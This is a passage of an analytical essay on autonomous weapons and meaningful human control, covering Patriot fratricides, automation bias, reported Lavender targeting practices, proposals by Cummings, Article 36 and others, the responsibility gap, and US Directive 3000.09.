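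The cadets and the public scored about the same on algorithm aversion, or rejecting good advice from a machine, at 44.4% and 45.1%. These figures are hard to interpret. About half the advice was correct, so if the rates cover all trials, roughly nine in ten people who received correct advice would not have switched their answers. Many of them had presumably chosen the right answer already. But crews can trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, writing that its computer correctly identified the Iranian airliner before the crew overruled it. This is hard to reconcile with Fleischman's account, in which the ship's software gave the airliner a misleading tag.

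The two experiments also did not measure how often people fail to step in, which is the most important danger in automatic mode because a Patriot then fires when its operator does nothing. Participants made a mistake only if they acted, by switching to a wrong answer. They also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas the Patriot crews saw the computer's classification first. A battery could copy this order by asking the operator to judge a track's speed and course before it displays the symbol. An operator with a minute to decide would have time for that, though perhaps not during a heavy attack.

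A more accurate machine may make its supervisor worse at catching its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the Patriot had mistaken only one flight in 10,000, some 60 batteries would have had about four false alarms among them in a month. Most crews would never have seen one, and would have had every reason to believe the next symbol.

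### Lavender and the time spent on each target

Missiles put the Patriot crews under time pressure. Supervisors can also run short of time when a computer produces more targets than they can examine, as allegedly happened with Lavender, a system that Israel has used in Gaza to recommend people as targets. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because people approve and carry out the attacks.

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israeli intelligence officers had often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. His sources were unnamed officers. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it was lawful.

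Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues also think the claim about seconds was probably incorrect, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. If so, the problem would lie in the commanders' choice of threshold. A commander who accepts less confidence lowers the threshold τ in Arkin's governor, and an analyst who then applies the rules carefully will still approve more mistaken attacks.

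If the officers did spend 20 seconds on each name, they had less excuse for rushing than the Patriot crews, because a person on a list is not usually about to attack the officer checking it. One officer could approve 180 names an hour at 20 seconds each, but only three at 20 minutes each. An army that wants 180 approvals an hour can meet a requirement for human signatures either by using 60 times as many officers or by accepting less checking.

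### Certifying the weapon or training the supervisor

Mary Cummings, a professor of robotics and former Navy fighter pilot, thinks it is a mistake to rely on operators at the last moment. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she suggests that meaningful human control may be a distraction and proposes "meaningful human certification" instead. Before an attack, people would certify that the target is legitimate and that the weapon can identify and engage it better than a human would in similar circumstances. She also wants to end American weapons manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

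Cummings supports this with an accident in which people had full control. In April 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two American helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller in a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller in the same aircraft who was talking to the pilots did not know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors. Nine years later, the Tornado's crew died in a similar way because the soldiers who fired were cut off from people with better information about the aircraft in the area. She is surely right that human control over firing does not make up for missing information.

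Cummings's other example supports her argument less well. In May 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates for a warehouse about 500 yards away. Planners usually prepare such attacks days or weeks ahead. They were certifying the target, as Cummings recommends, without the time pressure she blames for many errors, and they still chose the wrong building. She accepts that such mistakes happen but says the line of accountability is clear. It is clearer than it was for the Tornado, but it did not prevent the deaths.

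Cummings does not think that weapons relying on machine learning to recognise moving targets are close to passing her test. She describes an image classifier that failed to recognise vehicles in unusual positions, such as a school bus on its side. That was in 2019, and a current system would need to be tested again. Her proposal wasn't aimed primarily at the Patriot, which she considers mainly automated, but the Patriot shows what certification would involve.

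The Army would have had to test the system in realistic traffic, because a test with dozens of enemy missiles and only a few friendly jets could have made the 2003 criteria look excellent. The test would also have had to be large. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. To show that the system would shoot down fewer than one friendly aircraft in 20,000 flights, the Army would have needed 60,000 flights without a mistake, which is more than the coalition flew in the war. Simulations could have supplied that many flights, but they would have been realistic only if their designers thought to include broken IFF equipment, missing codes and interference.

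A certifier should compare the Patriot's automatic mode with the best combination of computer and crew, rather than with a human alone, and should also set a limit on mistakes. Nobody can shoot down a ballistic missile by hand, so the automatic mode would easily pass a "better than a human" test and might still fire at too many friendly aircraft.

Somebody must also have the power to reject the weapon if it tests badly. Hawley reports that tests before 2003 produced some of the same kinds of incident, and that the Army did not act on them. Making manufacturers liable would give them a reason to care about such results. But a manufacturer could fairly reply that it had not chosen the Tornado's route, trained the crew or left the Mode 1 codes out of the battery. The armed forces would have to answer for those decisions.

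The argument for better supervisors is based on how poorly the Army prepared the ones it had. The Defense Science Board wanted to give operators more control, along with new software, displays and training to support it. Hawley wants crews to train on hard cases instead of rote drills, learn from experience when to trust the system, and stay in the job long enough to become good at it. He points out that air traffic controllers and aircraft carrier deck crews perform reliably in dangerous and unpredictable conditions. The Army has since taught Patriot crews to question the computer's classifications, but when Hawley wrote in 2017, it had not lengthened their training much.

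Although Hawley advocates training, he considers it in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, because they can't stay alert through long periods when nothing happens. An Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Air-defence systems had been required to have "positive human control" for about 20 years, but Hawley says that developers and users thought little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" was enough to meet the requirement.

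Newer equipment and decades of experience have not removed the problem. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another (Defense-Aerospace, *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, 2025). Nobody was seriously injured.

Certification and supervision would have helped with different parts of the 2003 accidents. Tests in realistic air traffic could have exposed the broad criteria for classifying targets as missiles and the false tracks from interference, and no operator could have corrected either in a minute. But testers would probably not have predicted that a battery would go to war without its communications equipment, next to a flight path, on a night when a Tornado's IFF had failed. A crew with a link to headquarters and some practice with false alarms would have had a reasonable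 chance of recognizing the problem. If a battery loses its link, its commander could restrict it to engaging ballistic missiles. This would leave the battery less able to defend itself, but it would have spared the Tornado.

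## The proposal for meaningful human control

Cummings proposed certifying weapons as an alternative to "meaningful human control", a standard that campaigners had introduced six years earlier. The phrase comes from *Killer Robots* (2013) by Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law and is named after the treaty article on weapons reviews.

Article 36 was responding to an inconsistency in British policy. A minister had told Parliament that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". In a 2011 note, however, the Ministry of Defence had written that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without human approval. The ministry thought this would be "entirely legal" if the aircraft's control system properly assessed distinction, proportionality and the other principles of IHL. Arkin was designing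 much the same weapon. Article 36 argued that a promise of human control meant little until the government explained what that control involved.

The proposal was that people must control each individual attack, and that merely setting the limits of a mission is not enough. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting each target, the aims of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon. A person must start the attack with a positive action, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

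This list omits the power to stop an attack, though Article 36 did not claim the list was complete. An operator could launch a well-researched attack, stop monitoring it, and still satisfy the list. Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several targets, but held that people lose control when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need fresh thought. Whether people keep control therefore depends largely on what counts as one attack, the question on which the ICRC and the essay on the command centre disagree.

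Article 36 also doubted that software could comply with the law in the relevant sense. In its view, the law gets its force from people who could break it and repeatedly choose not to. A machine that cannot disobey makes no such choice, and nobody wants a machine that can disobey. This may be true of how customary law develops, but hospital patients do not benefit from an attacker's freedom to bomb them. A commander who fits a weapon with a constraint against attacking hospitals also chooses to comply, but makes that choice before the attack.

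The phrase spread quickly and lost some of its meaning. In 2014 UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noticed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they wanted control over attacks, weapons or certain functions of weapons. Article 36 (2015) told British MPs that control had to be more than pressing a button on a computer's instruction. Governments have since agreed on other wording. The 2019 guiding principles keep humans responsible for decisions to use lethal force, and the 2026 elements refer to "control and human judgement".

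### Conditions drawn from existing weapons

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, began with weapons that nobody considers out of control. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, but still controls the missile. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on fires a weapon without controlling it. The difference is that the pilot knows enough to judge whether the attack is lawful. They concluded that meaningful human control has three components:

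1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Design, testing and training give them effective control over the weapon.

These conditions sensibly imply that neither crew in the Patriot accidents had meaningful control, although soldiers were supervising both batteries. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado made a conscious decision, but they lacked information and the Army had trained them badly. On Hawley's account, the tactical director in the F/A-18 case did not decide to launch anything.

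Horowitz and Scharre argue against a stricter standard from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts and campaigners. In 2014 the committee demanded that commanders have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre object that this would have outlawed the catapult, and even the sling, because no one can stop a stone after launching it.

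They are right about full awareness, which no commander has ever had. The stone is a weaker example, because it lands within seconds and little can change in that time. The Harpy NG, a newer version of the Israeli radar-hunting drone, can search for up to nine hours. A standard could require the power to abort only for weapons that stay in the air long enough for the facts to change.

They also leave open whether meaningful human control is a new legal requirement or just a way of complying with the existing rules of IHL. If it is just a way of complying, a weapon whose built-in constraints guaranteed that its attacks followed those rules would need no further human control. If it is a new requirement, the same weapon could still be illegal.

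### A graded model

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, reject a single standard for all weapons. They want people to catch the machine's mistakes, to remain criminally responsible for its attacks, and to make the moral decision to kill. How closely a person must control a weapon to do this depends on its mission, its surroundings and its capabilities. They distinguish five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

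| Level | Who does what | When the model allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
| 3 | A program selects targets and a person must approve each attack | Planned attacks on targets that people chose earlier, or attacks on people where there are no civilians, such as on the high seas |
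| 4 | A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort | Purely defensive use against objects, such as incoming missiles |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks targets to meet goals that people set beforehand | Never, unless the limits of area and time are so tight that the choice of target is still a person's |

Levels 3 and 4 also need an international agreement that names the exception. Only levels 4 and 5 are autonomous weapons under the definition used here, so the model would forbid nearly all of them except missile defences.

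Amoroso and Tamburrini assume only that people and machines make different mistakes, not that people make fewer. Researchers have fooled image classifiers into mistaking school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, mistakes few soldiers would make. Suppose a machine wrongly selects 20 civilians in 1,000 cases, and a person who checks its choices independently would wrongly approve 5% of them. If the weapon fires only with the person's approval, one civilian dies instead of 20. But if the person trusts the machine and approves 90% of its mistakes, 18 die. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that automation bias gets worse when a person's only job is to override decisions the machine has already made. At level 4, the model relies on this arrangement to protect people from the weapon's mistakes.

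The Patriot killed three aircrew in Iraq, although using it in automatic mode against missiles seems to fit the level 4 exception, because it defends against objects. This can be addressed within the model, since an exception may also specify the surroundings, but whoever wrote the rule would have had to anticipate 41,000 friendly flights.

Amoroso and Tamburrini give a better example, the British Brimstone missile, which can search for targets inside a box that an operator has drawn on a map. The first version always worked this way and did not satisfy the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently requested a modification that let a person pick the target with a laser. At least one air force thus decided that limits set beforehand were not enough for a war among civilians.

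The proposal lists capabilities that call for closer control, such as loitering, learning and operating in swarms, but none that would justify looser supervision. A manufacturer who fitted an excellent ethical governor would therefore gain nothing from it under the proposal's default rule. The proposal's justification for this rule is prudence, since nobody can yet predict how such weapons will behave. But the rule could also discourage manufacturers from building constraints that would save lives at any level of control. It would be hard to negotiate as well, because countries that already own missile defences would need other countries' agreement to keep using them.

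### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, approach the problem through the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with agoraphobia may see that he ought to go outside to rescue somebody, but his phobia stops him. A brainwashed man may act on reasons, but they are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the mechanism through which people act, and adapt both conditions to it.

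Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. They explain it with Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you watch Federer win a Wimbledon final on television and conclude that he is this year's champion. In fact, rain has stopped play, and the BBC is showing last year's final, which he also won. After you switch off, play resumes and he wins again. Your belief is true, but it is not knowledge, because you would have believed the same thing if he had lost. On Nozick's account, knowledge requires a belief that you would hold if it were true and would not hold if it were false.

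Machines can be right by luck in the same way. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies very well, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a weapon to track the relevant facts, so that it would detect children at the target if they were there and would not report them if they were not. It must also track what the people behind it have reason to do, and change its behaviour when the facts change those reasons. They do not require perfect reliability, and accept that someone must set a reasonable threshold for each purpose.

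The reasons a weapon tracks do not have to be good ones. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot distinguish civilians from combatants and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, the weapon tracks her reasons and is under meaningful human control. This sounds odd, but denying it would let her plead that she had no control over her own war crime. Since a weapon used unlawfully can still be under meaningful human control, such control can't be the only standard for these weapons.

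The reasons a weapon tracks do not have to be the operator's. They can be those of its designers or of legislators, so a governor that refuses a commander's unlawful order may still be under human control. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) describes a later proposal by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio for ranking reasons that conflict. In one example, a self-driving car lets its owner take the wheel but takes it back when she fails to slow down for an obstruction. The car follows her immediate wishes only if they do not conflict with more general reasons, such as safety. Arkin's governor ranks an attack order below the laws of war in the same way, and his two-key override reverses the ranking.

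### Tracing

The second condition, tracing, requires that the weapon's behaviour lead back to at least one person who helped design or use it. This person must be in a position to understand what the weapon can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably blame them for those effects.

The person may have exercised this understanding well before the attack. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid an accident, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. An airline pilot normally defers to the aircraft's collision-avoidance system in an emergency, but should check before the flight that the system will let them act as they should. If the pilot couldn't have discovered a fault, the engineers or inspectors may be responsible.

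Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also describe how tracing can fail even when everyone means well. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility, but bad training has led them to overestimate the weapon. Tracing fails because no single person both knows the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use.

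### A constrained weapon without a supervisor

The drone with the hospital rule can now take both tests, supposing that nobody watches it after launch.

The weapon tracks badly because it responds to the map rather than to whether patients are present, just as the classifier responded to the snow. It fires outside the gymnasium full of patients, and it would hold fire near a mapped hospital that had been empty for months.

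Engineers could improve the constraints by updating the map hourly, adding a detector for stretchers and ambulances, and having the drone hold fire near any large building it could not check. Commanders could also simplify the drone's surroundings, for example by keeping it over open water. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the similar example of separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot handle cyclists. With enough of these measures, the drone might track the facts about patients better than a tired soldier does.

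None of this ensures tracing. Suppose the people behind the improved drone know and believe the following:

| Person | Understands what the drone can and can't detect? | Expects to answer for the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Yes | No, because the commander decides where to use it |
| Military lawyer | Only from the written description of the rules | Only for approving the description |
| Map supplier | Only that the map can be out of date | No |
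| Commander | No, she believes that it "won't hit hospitals" | Yes |

Nobody satisfies both parts of the condition. Improving the constraints would not change any of these answers, and could make the commander's answer worse. If the drone refuses 50 bad attacks in a row, she will have good evidence that it protects patients, but no experience of the cases in which it doesn't.

If training taught her how the drone finds hospitals and what it misses, she would satisfy both parts of the tracing condition before the launch, without supervising the attack. Arkin's responsibility advisor is meant to do something similar. A live supervisor who does not understand the machine does not help meet the condition, as the Patriot crews showed.

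Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes whether the weapon can obey the law in that particular place, whether conditions might call for closer supervision, whether anyone could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. They doubt that commanders will manage all this just because a procedure requires it. They conclude that a weapon of the kind available in 2018 would not be under meaningful human control if it attacked without supervision in an unstructured environment, but they leave open the possibility that a future one might be.

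### The responsibility gap

Tracing is meant to prevent responsibility gaps, which Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines as situations in which no moral agent is responsible. Robert Sparrow gave the best-known argument that autonomous weapons create such gaps in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An army can fight justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
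2. It is unfair to hold people responsible for what they could neither control nor predict.
3. Programmers cannot control or predict which targets an autonomous weapon will choose, and if they have warned its users of this, they are not to blame.
4. The commander who sends the weapon out cannot control or predict its choices either.
5. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
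6. Nobody can therefore fairly be held responsible for some of the deaths, and it is wrong to use the weapon.

In a later definition, which Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, Sparrow calls a weapon autonomous only if it is complex enough that some uncertainty remains about what it will attack, and why, even when it works perfectly. A landmine would hardly meet this definition. Rules that a commander can read, like those in Arkin's robot, reduce this uncertainty but don't remove it.

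The usual reply is that the commander is responsible. Susanne Burri, whose view Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, argues that a conscientious commander would use the weapon only where it can reliably recognise conditions that make killing permissible, and that a commander who uses it elsewhere is responsible for the result. Johannes Himmelreich defines the commander's control more exactly, saying that she controls an outcome if she could give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave the order and would not occur if she didn't.

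Whether this makes her responsible for the patients in the gymnasium depends on which situations count as relevantly similar. If only situations with patients in the gymnasium and an armoured vehicle stopping outside count, sending the drone kills the patients every time, so she controls their deaths. If every situation that would have looked the same to her counts, the gymnasium is usually empty, so she does not control their deaths. Amoroso and Tamburrini think commanders in a crowded battle know too little to judge which situations are similar, so the gap remains.

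But she can be at fault without having predicted the particular building. Anyone who sends a drone into a shelled city can predict that people will have moved and that some of the map will be wrong. She can fairly be held responsible for taking that risk, just as a driver who speeds past a school can be held responsible for hitting a child he didn't see. This seems to me the best reply to Sparrow, though it won't always support a criminal charge. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that a conviction for a war crime requires intent or knowledge, and she had neither.

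Official approval of the weapon may also give her an excuse. Kozlovski discusses an imaginary executive who rejects a job applicant on the recommendation of an accredited computer system. The system is biased against Black women, but the executive has good reason to trust it and no access to its reasoning. It would be unfair to blame him for the discrimination, and he cannot explain it. A commander whose weapon has passed its legal review is in a similar position. Cummings's certification would therefore move some responsibility from the commander to the certifiers, which is good only if they know they will have to answer for it.

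Designers are the next candidates. The people who chose the 500-metre rule and the map knew at least that the drone would ignore any hospital missing from the map. Amoroso and Tamburrini expect each designer to cite a limited role, the system's complexity and the impossibility of testing for every battle. Some of these excuses will be true. An army could reduce the problem by appointing one person who has the power to reject the design and accepts responsibility for all of it.

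States could also pay for all the civilian harm their autonomous weapons cause, whether or not anyone was at fault. The patients' families would then get compensation without having to prove what a programmer knew. Amoroso and Tamburrini object to this as a substitute for criminal responsibility, because compensation does not condemn a crime. They quote the Nuremberg tribunal's remark that crimes against international law are "committed by men, not by abstract entities". But the gymnasium case may not involve a crime, and a human gunner who made the same reasonable mistake would probably not go to prison either. Nobody may owe more than compensation and a better map for an accident.

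If the army keeps using the same drone with the same map after it hits a gymnasium, commanders and programmers can both predict that it will hit another. They then have the knowledge that Sparrow says they lack, and can no longer use ignorance as an excuse. The responsibility gap is therefore widest for new kinds of accident, and it will close only if someone investigates those accidents and tells the next commander what happened.

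### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, and Peter Asaro would object to autonomous weapons even if the ethical constraints were flawless and somebody had agreed to answer for every attack. Horowitz and Scharre cite Heyns for the view that killing involves moral judgements which people ought to make even if a machine could make them lawfully. Asaro argues from the right to dignity that a person may be killed only if another person has considered whether to take that life. On this view, a machine can't appreciate what it means for a person to die, even though it can sort people into lawful and unlawful targets.

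Amoroso and Tamburrini adopt a related argument from Sparrow that even enemies must acknowledge each other as persons, which requires a relationship between the one who kills and the one who dies. When an autonomous weapon selects a soldier as a target, nobody has decided that this soldier should die, and Sparrow finds this absence of human intention profoundly disrespectful.

Burri replies that a machine cannot be disrespectful, any more than a lion hunting its prey can. That is true of the machine, but unlike the lion, it is sent to kill by people. Any disrespect comes from the people who built and launched the weapon so that they would not have to decide.

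A stronger reply is that an attacker owes the people in danger the most accurate attack possible, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Suppose Arkin's hypothesis is right, and in a given campaign attacks approved by people kill ten civilians while attacks by an autonomous weapon kill four. Insisting on human approval for the sake of dignity would then mean accepting six more deaths, and it is hard to see how that respects the six people, who would surely have preferred to live.

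This reply works well for civilians but less well for enemy soldiers, who are also persons. A more accurate weapon does not benefit a soldier whom the law allows it to kill. A human attacker might show him mercy, as Scharre's team did to the girl with the goats, but a weapon's legal constraints would not spare him even if they worked flawlessly.

Existing weapons are a problem for the dignity argument. An artillery crew that shells a map reference does not consider whether any particular soldier should live, and most of Heyns's and Asaro's readers probably don't think artillery is inherently wrong. Defenders of the argument can answer that somebody chose that place and moment, knowing roughly who was there. But a commander who sends an autonomous weapon to attack a known tank column for ten minutes does the same. The argument is most persuasive against weapons that hunt people over a wide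 area for hours, and it hardly applies to one that shoots down missiles. Where it does apply, dignity has to be weighed against lives. Six civilians seem too many to sacrifice for it, although people who regard dignity as an absolute right would reject the comparison.

### During the attack or beforehand

Asaro believes that an operator must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. The legal scholar Mark Roorda believes that commanders can exercise enough control beforehand by following NATO's targeting procedures, which would restrict the weapon to places where it behaves as they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle, because a person can control an outcome from a distance in space and time. But they agree with the critics that these procedures may not provide enough control in practice, because following them doesn't guarantee that the commander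 understands the weapon.

The ICRC's legal case for control during the attack rests on the duty to cancel an unlawful one. How much this matters depends on how likely the facts are to change. Suppose the chance that civilians enter the target area is p in each minute. The chance that they have entered it after t minutes is then

1 − (1 − p)ᵗ

With an invented p of 1% for a city and 0.001% for a stretch of open sea, the results are:

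| Time since a person last checked | City | Open sea |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.5% | 0.0005% |
| 20 minutes | 18% | 0.02% |
| 9 hours | 99.6% | 0.5% |

A commander could reasonably rely on limits set nine hours earlier at sea, but perhaps not on limits set 20 minutes earlier in a city. Asaro and Roorda may each be right about different weapons. A built-in constraint that reliably detects civilians would extend how long a commander could rely on the limits, but one that only uses a map would not.

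Kozlovski raises a difficulty that better detection would not solve. Sometimes the reasons for and against an action do not show that either choice is better, or that the two are equally good. In his example, an officer facing a mutiny over unpaid wages could reasonably negotiate or punish, and Kozlovski thinks it absurd to give each consideration a numerical weight and calculate the answer. He also doubts that programming moral boundaries into a system would help, because the reasons can still fail to settle the choice between the options they allow. Many proportionality decisions seem to be like this. If a command centre has nine civilians inside, one conscientious commander might attack and another might wait.

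One solution he suggests is that the system recognise such cases and refer them to a person. For a weapon, this means that somebody must be available during the attack. Engineers could instead program the weapon to hold fire whenever the reasons don't settle the matter. A system for allocating organs doesn't have that option, because some patient must receive the organ. Holding fire would often be the right rule for a drone hunting vehicles, but it could be disastrous for a battery defending a city against missiles. In that case, someone prepared to answer for the choice would have to make it beforehand.

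Live control also depends on a working radio link. The West Point cadets could check the AI's advice against a picture of the aircraft, but an operator whose link is jammed sees nothing. The weapon could then finish any attack that a person had recently approved and hold fire until the link returned. But the enemy would soon learn that jamming prevents new attacks, and the weapon's owners would want to let it keep attacking with only its built-in constraints.

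## The United States: Directive 3000.09 and the limits set by an AI supplier

The US Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, has had a written policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot finish an attack within its set limits must stop or ask an operator. The directive does not require anyone to watch the weapon before then. In 2026 the department had a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let it use the company's models in fully autonomous weapons.

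Horowitz and Scharre, who proposed three components of meaningful human control in 2015, both worked on this policy. Scharre led the group that drafted the original directive, according to *Noteworthy* (Scharre, 2023), a commentary on the revision. Horowitz ran the Pentagon office that presented the revision, which he said was "not a major policy change" and prohibited no particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). The text grew from 15 pages to 24. According to a later article in Breaking Defense (2023), the additions clarified how officials should review a weapon but imposed no major new limits.

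### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The directive's central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats in Geneva have preferred this phrase to "human control".

The directive's requirement for human judgment applies to the design of the weapon, and a commander can exercise that judgment before launch. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires senior officials to check that a design allows for human judgment in the "planning and employment processes" the department intends for the weapon. A commander who chooses the district, the hour and the type of target, then launches a drone to search for it, may have exercised all the judgment the policy requires.

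The directive's definitions confirm that it imposes no general duty to supervise. It defines an autonomous weapon much as this report does, and separately defines a subset that an operator supervises and can override. The separate definition would be unnecessary if every autonomous weapon needed a supervisor.

The directive does not define "appropriate". Both the directive and Amoroso and Tamburrini's graded model let the amount of control vary, but the model lists which missions allow which level. The directive leaves that decision to the officials who review each weapon, so an outsider cannot predict what they will accept.

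One of the department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, comes closer to a duty to supervise. It requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate" AI systems that show unintended behaviour. Someone has to notice the behaviour before they can switch the system off, so a weapon that nobody monitors would fit this principle poorly. But the principle does not explicitly require anyone to monitor the weapon, and it does not cover autonomous weapons that use no AI.

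The directive also gives little guidance on who answers for a mistake. It requires people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to use appropriate care and obey the law of war, and personnel remain responsible for their use of AI. If the drone hits the gymnasium full of patients, an investigator would know to examine the commander's care in launching it, but not whether the commander may rely on the officials who approved the weapon.

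### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces can field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three at both stages. The third is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

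Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review. The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" does not. The directive also exempts some supervised autonomous weapons that defend against attacks by objects, and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

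Applied to some familiar weapons, the rules seem to give these results:

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at a tank formation that an operator has chosen | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Patriot in automatic mode, defending a base against missiles | No | Supervised defence against objects |
| Jammer that finds and disables enemy drones by itself | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |
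| Drone that searches for any enemy radar | Yes | Selects its own targets |
| Drone that searches a district for armoured vehicles | Yes | Selects its own targets |

The exemption for the Patriot is hard to reconcile with the accidents of 2003, which happened under supervision. A new system of the same type would still have to pass tests and a legal review, but the three officials would not have to ask whether its operators had enough time and information to supervise it.

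The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the department intends to use them. Just Security reported in July 2026 that some weapons can operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Changing one setting may be enough to let such a weapon select its own targets. The directive forbids commanders to use a weapon outside its exemption without senior approval, but this helps only if they know that changing the setting takes the weapon outside the exemption.

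It is unclear how often the review has happened. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found "no weapon system is known" to have gone through it. In January 2023, a department official who was asked about this would not comment on individual weapons. The review may have discouraged some designs before anyone submitted them, or it may have had almost no effect.

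The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver covers the senior approvals and the checks that go with them, but not the underlying policy. A weapon fielded under a waiver must still stop or get operator input when it cannot keep to its limits, but three senior officials will not have verified that it does.

### Testing

The three officials must see plans for realistic tests before they approve development, and must see that the tests cover possible enemy actions before the weapon is fielded. The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work against an enemy who adapts. It sets no acceptable error rate, but it requires the under secretary for research to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It states that minimising failures does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking.

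The directive defines "failure" broadly, to include human error, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" as well as broken parts and bad code. A tester could therefore count the attack on the gymnasium as a failure even though the drone's software did what its programmers intended. The definition is useful because a test that only checked whether the drone followed its written rules would have passed it.

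After the first operational tests, the department must check that later software changes have not damaged critical safety features. A change in how the weapon moves between states, such as standby and ready, may require new tests of the whole system. On Hawley's account, such a test might have saved Lieutenant White in 2003, because under the standby arrangement then in use, making the launchers ready in effect meant firing them. But soldiers improvised that arrangement during a war, through an order about how to use the launchers, and the testing rules are written mainly for changes that engineers make.

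The directive also requires proof that users can reprogram a weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour. If an investigation finds that the drone ignores hospitals in temporary buildings, the army should be able to correct every drone of that type within days. However, a hurried correction could introduce another fault into all of them.

### Stop or ask

The duty to stop or ask covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. They must complete attacks within a time, an area and other limits "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do so must end the attack or get further input from an operator before it continues. In symbols,

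continue ⇔ C ∨ (L ∧ I)

where C means that the weapon can finish the attack within its limits, L that its link to the operator works, and I that the operator tells it to go on.

Suppose a commander gives a drone 20 minutes to search a district, and an attack takes 40 seconds from decision to impact. The limit applies to the whole attack, so the drone must begin its last one by 19 minutes and 20 seconds. If it finds a vehicle ten seconds after that, it must leave the vehicle alone or ask an operator to extend the limit. An operator who agrees does so knowing the target and the time.

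This rule is sensible for limits that a machine can measure, but it works much less well for the other ways of exceeding a constraint. If the enemy feeds the drone a false position, the drone may calculate that it is inside its area while it flies over the next town. C appears to be true, so the drone doesn't stop. At the gymnasium, the drone is in the right district at the right time and no hospital appears on its map, so again it doesn't query a human.

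No commander intended to bomb patients, so it is fair to say that the drone failed to act consistently with the commander's intentions. But to follow those intentions, the drone would have to infer what the commander would have wanted if she had known about the patients. Designers can build and test the narrower rule, under which the drone compares its position, the time and other measurements with limits that somebody has entered. They can also add limits that make the drone consult a person more often, for example near any building large enough to shelter a crowd.

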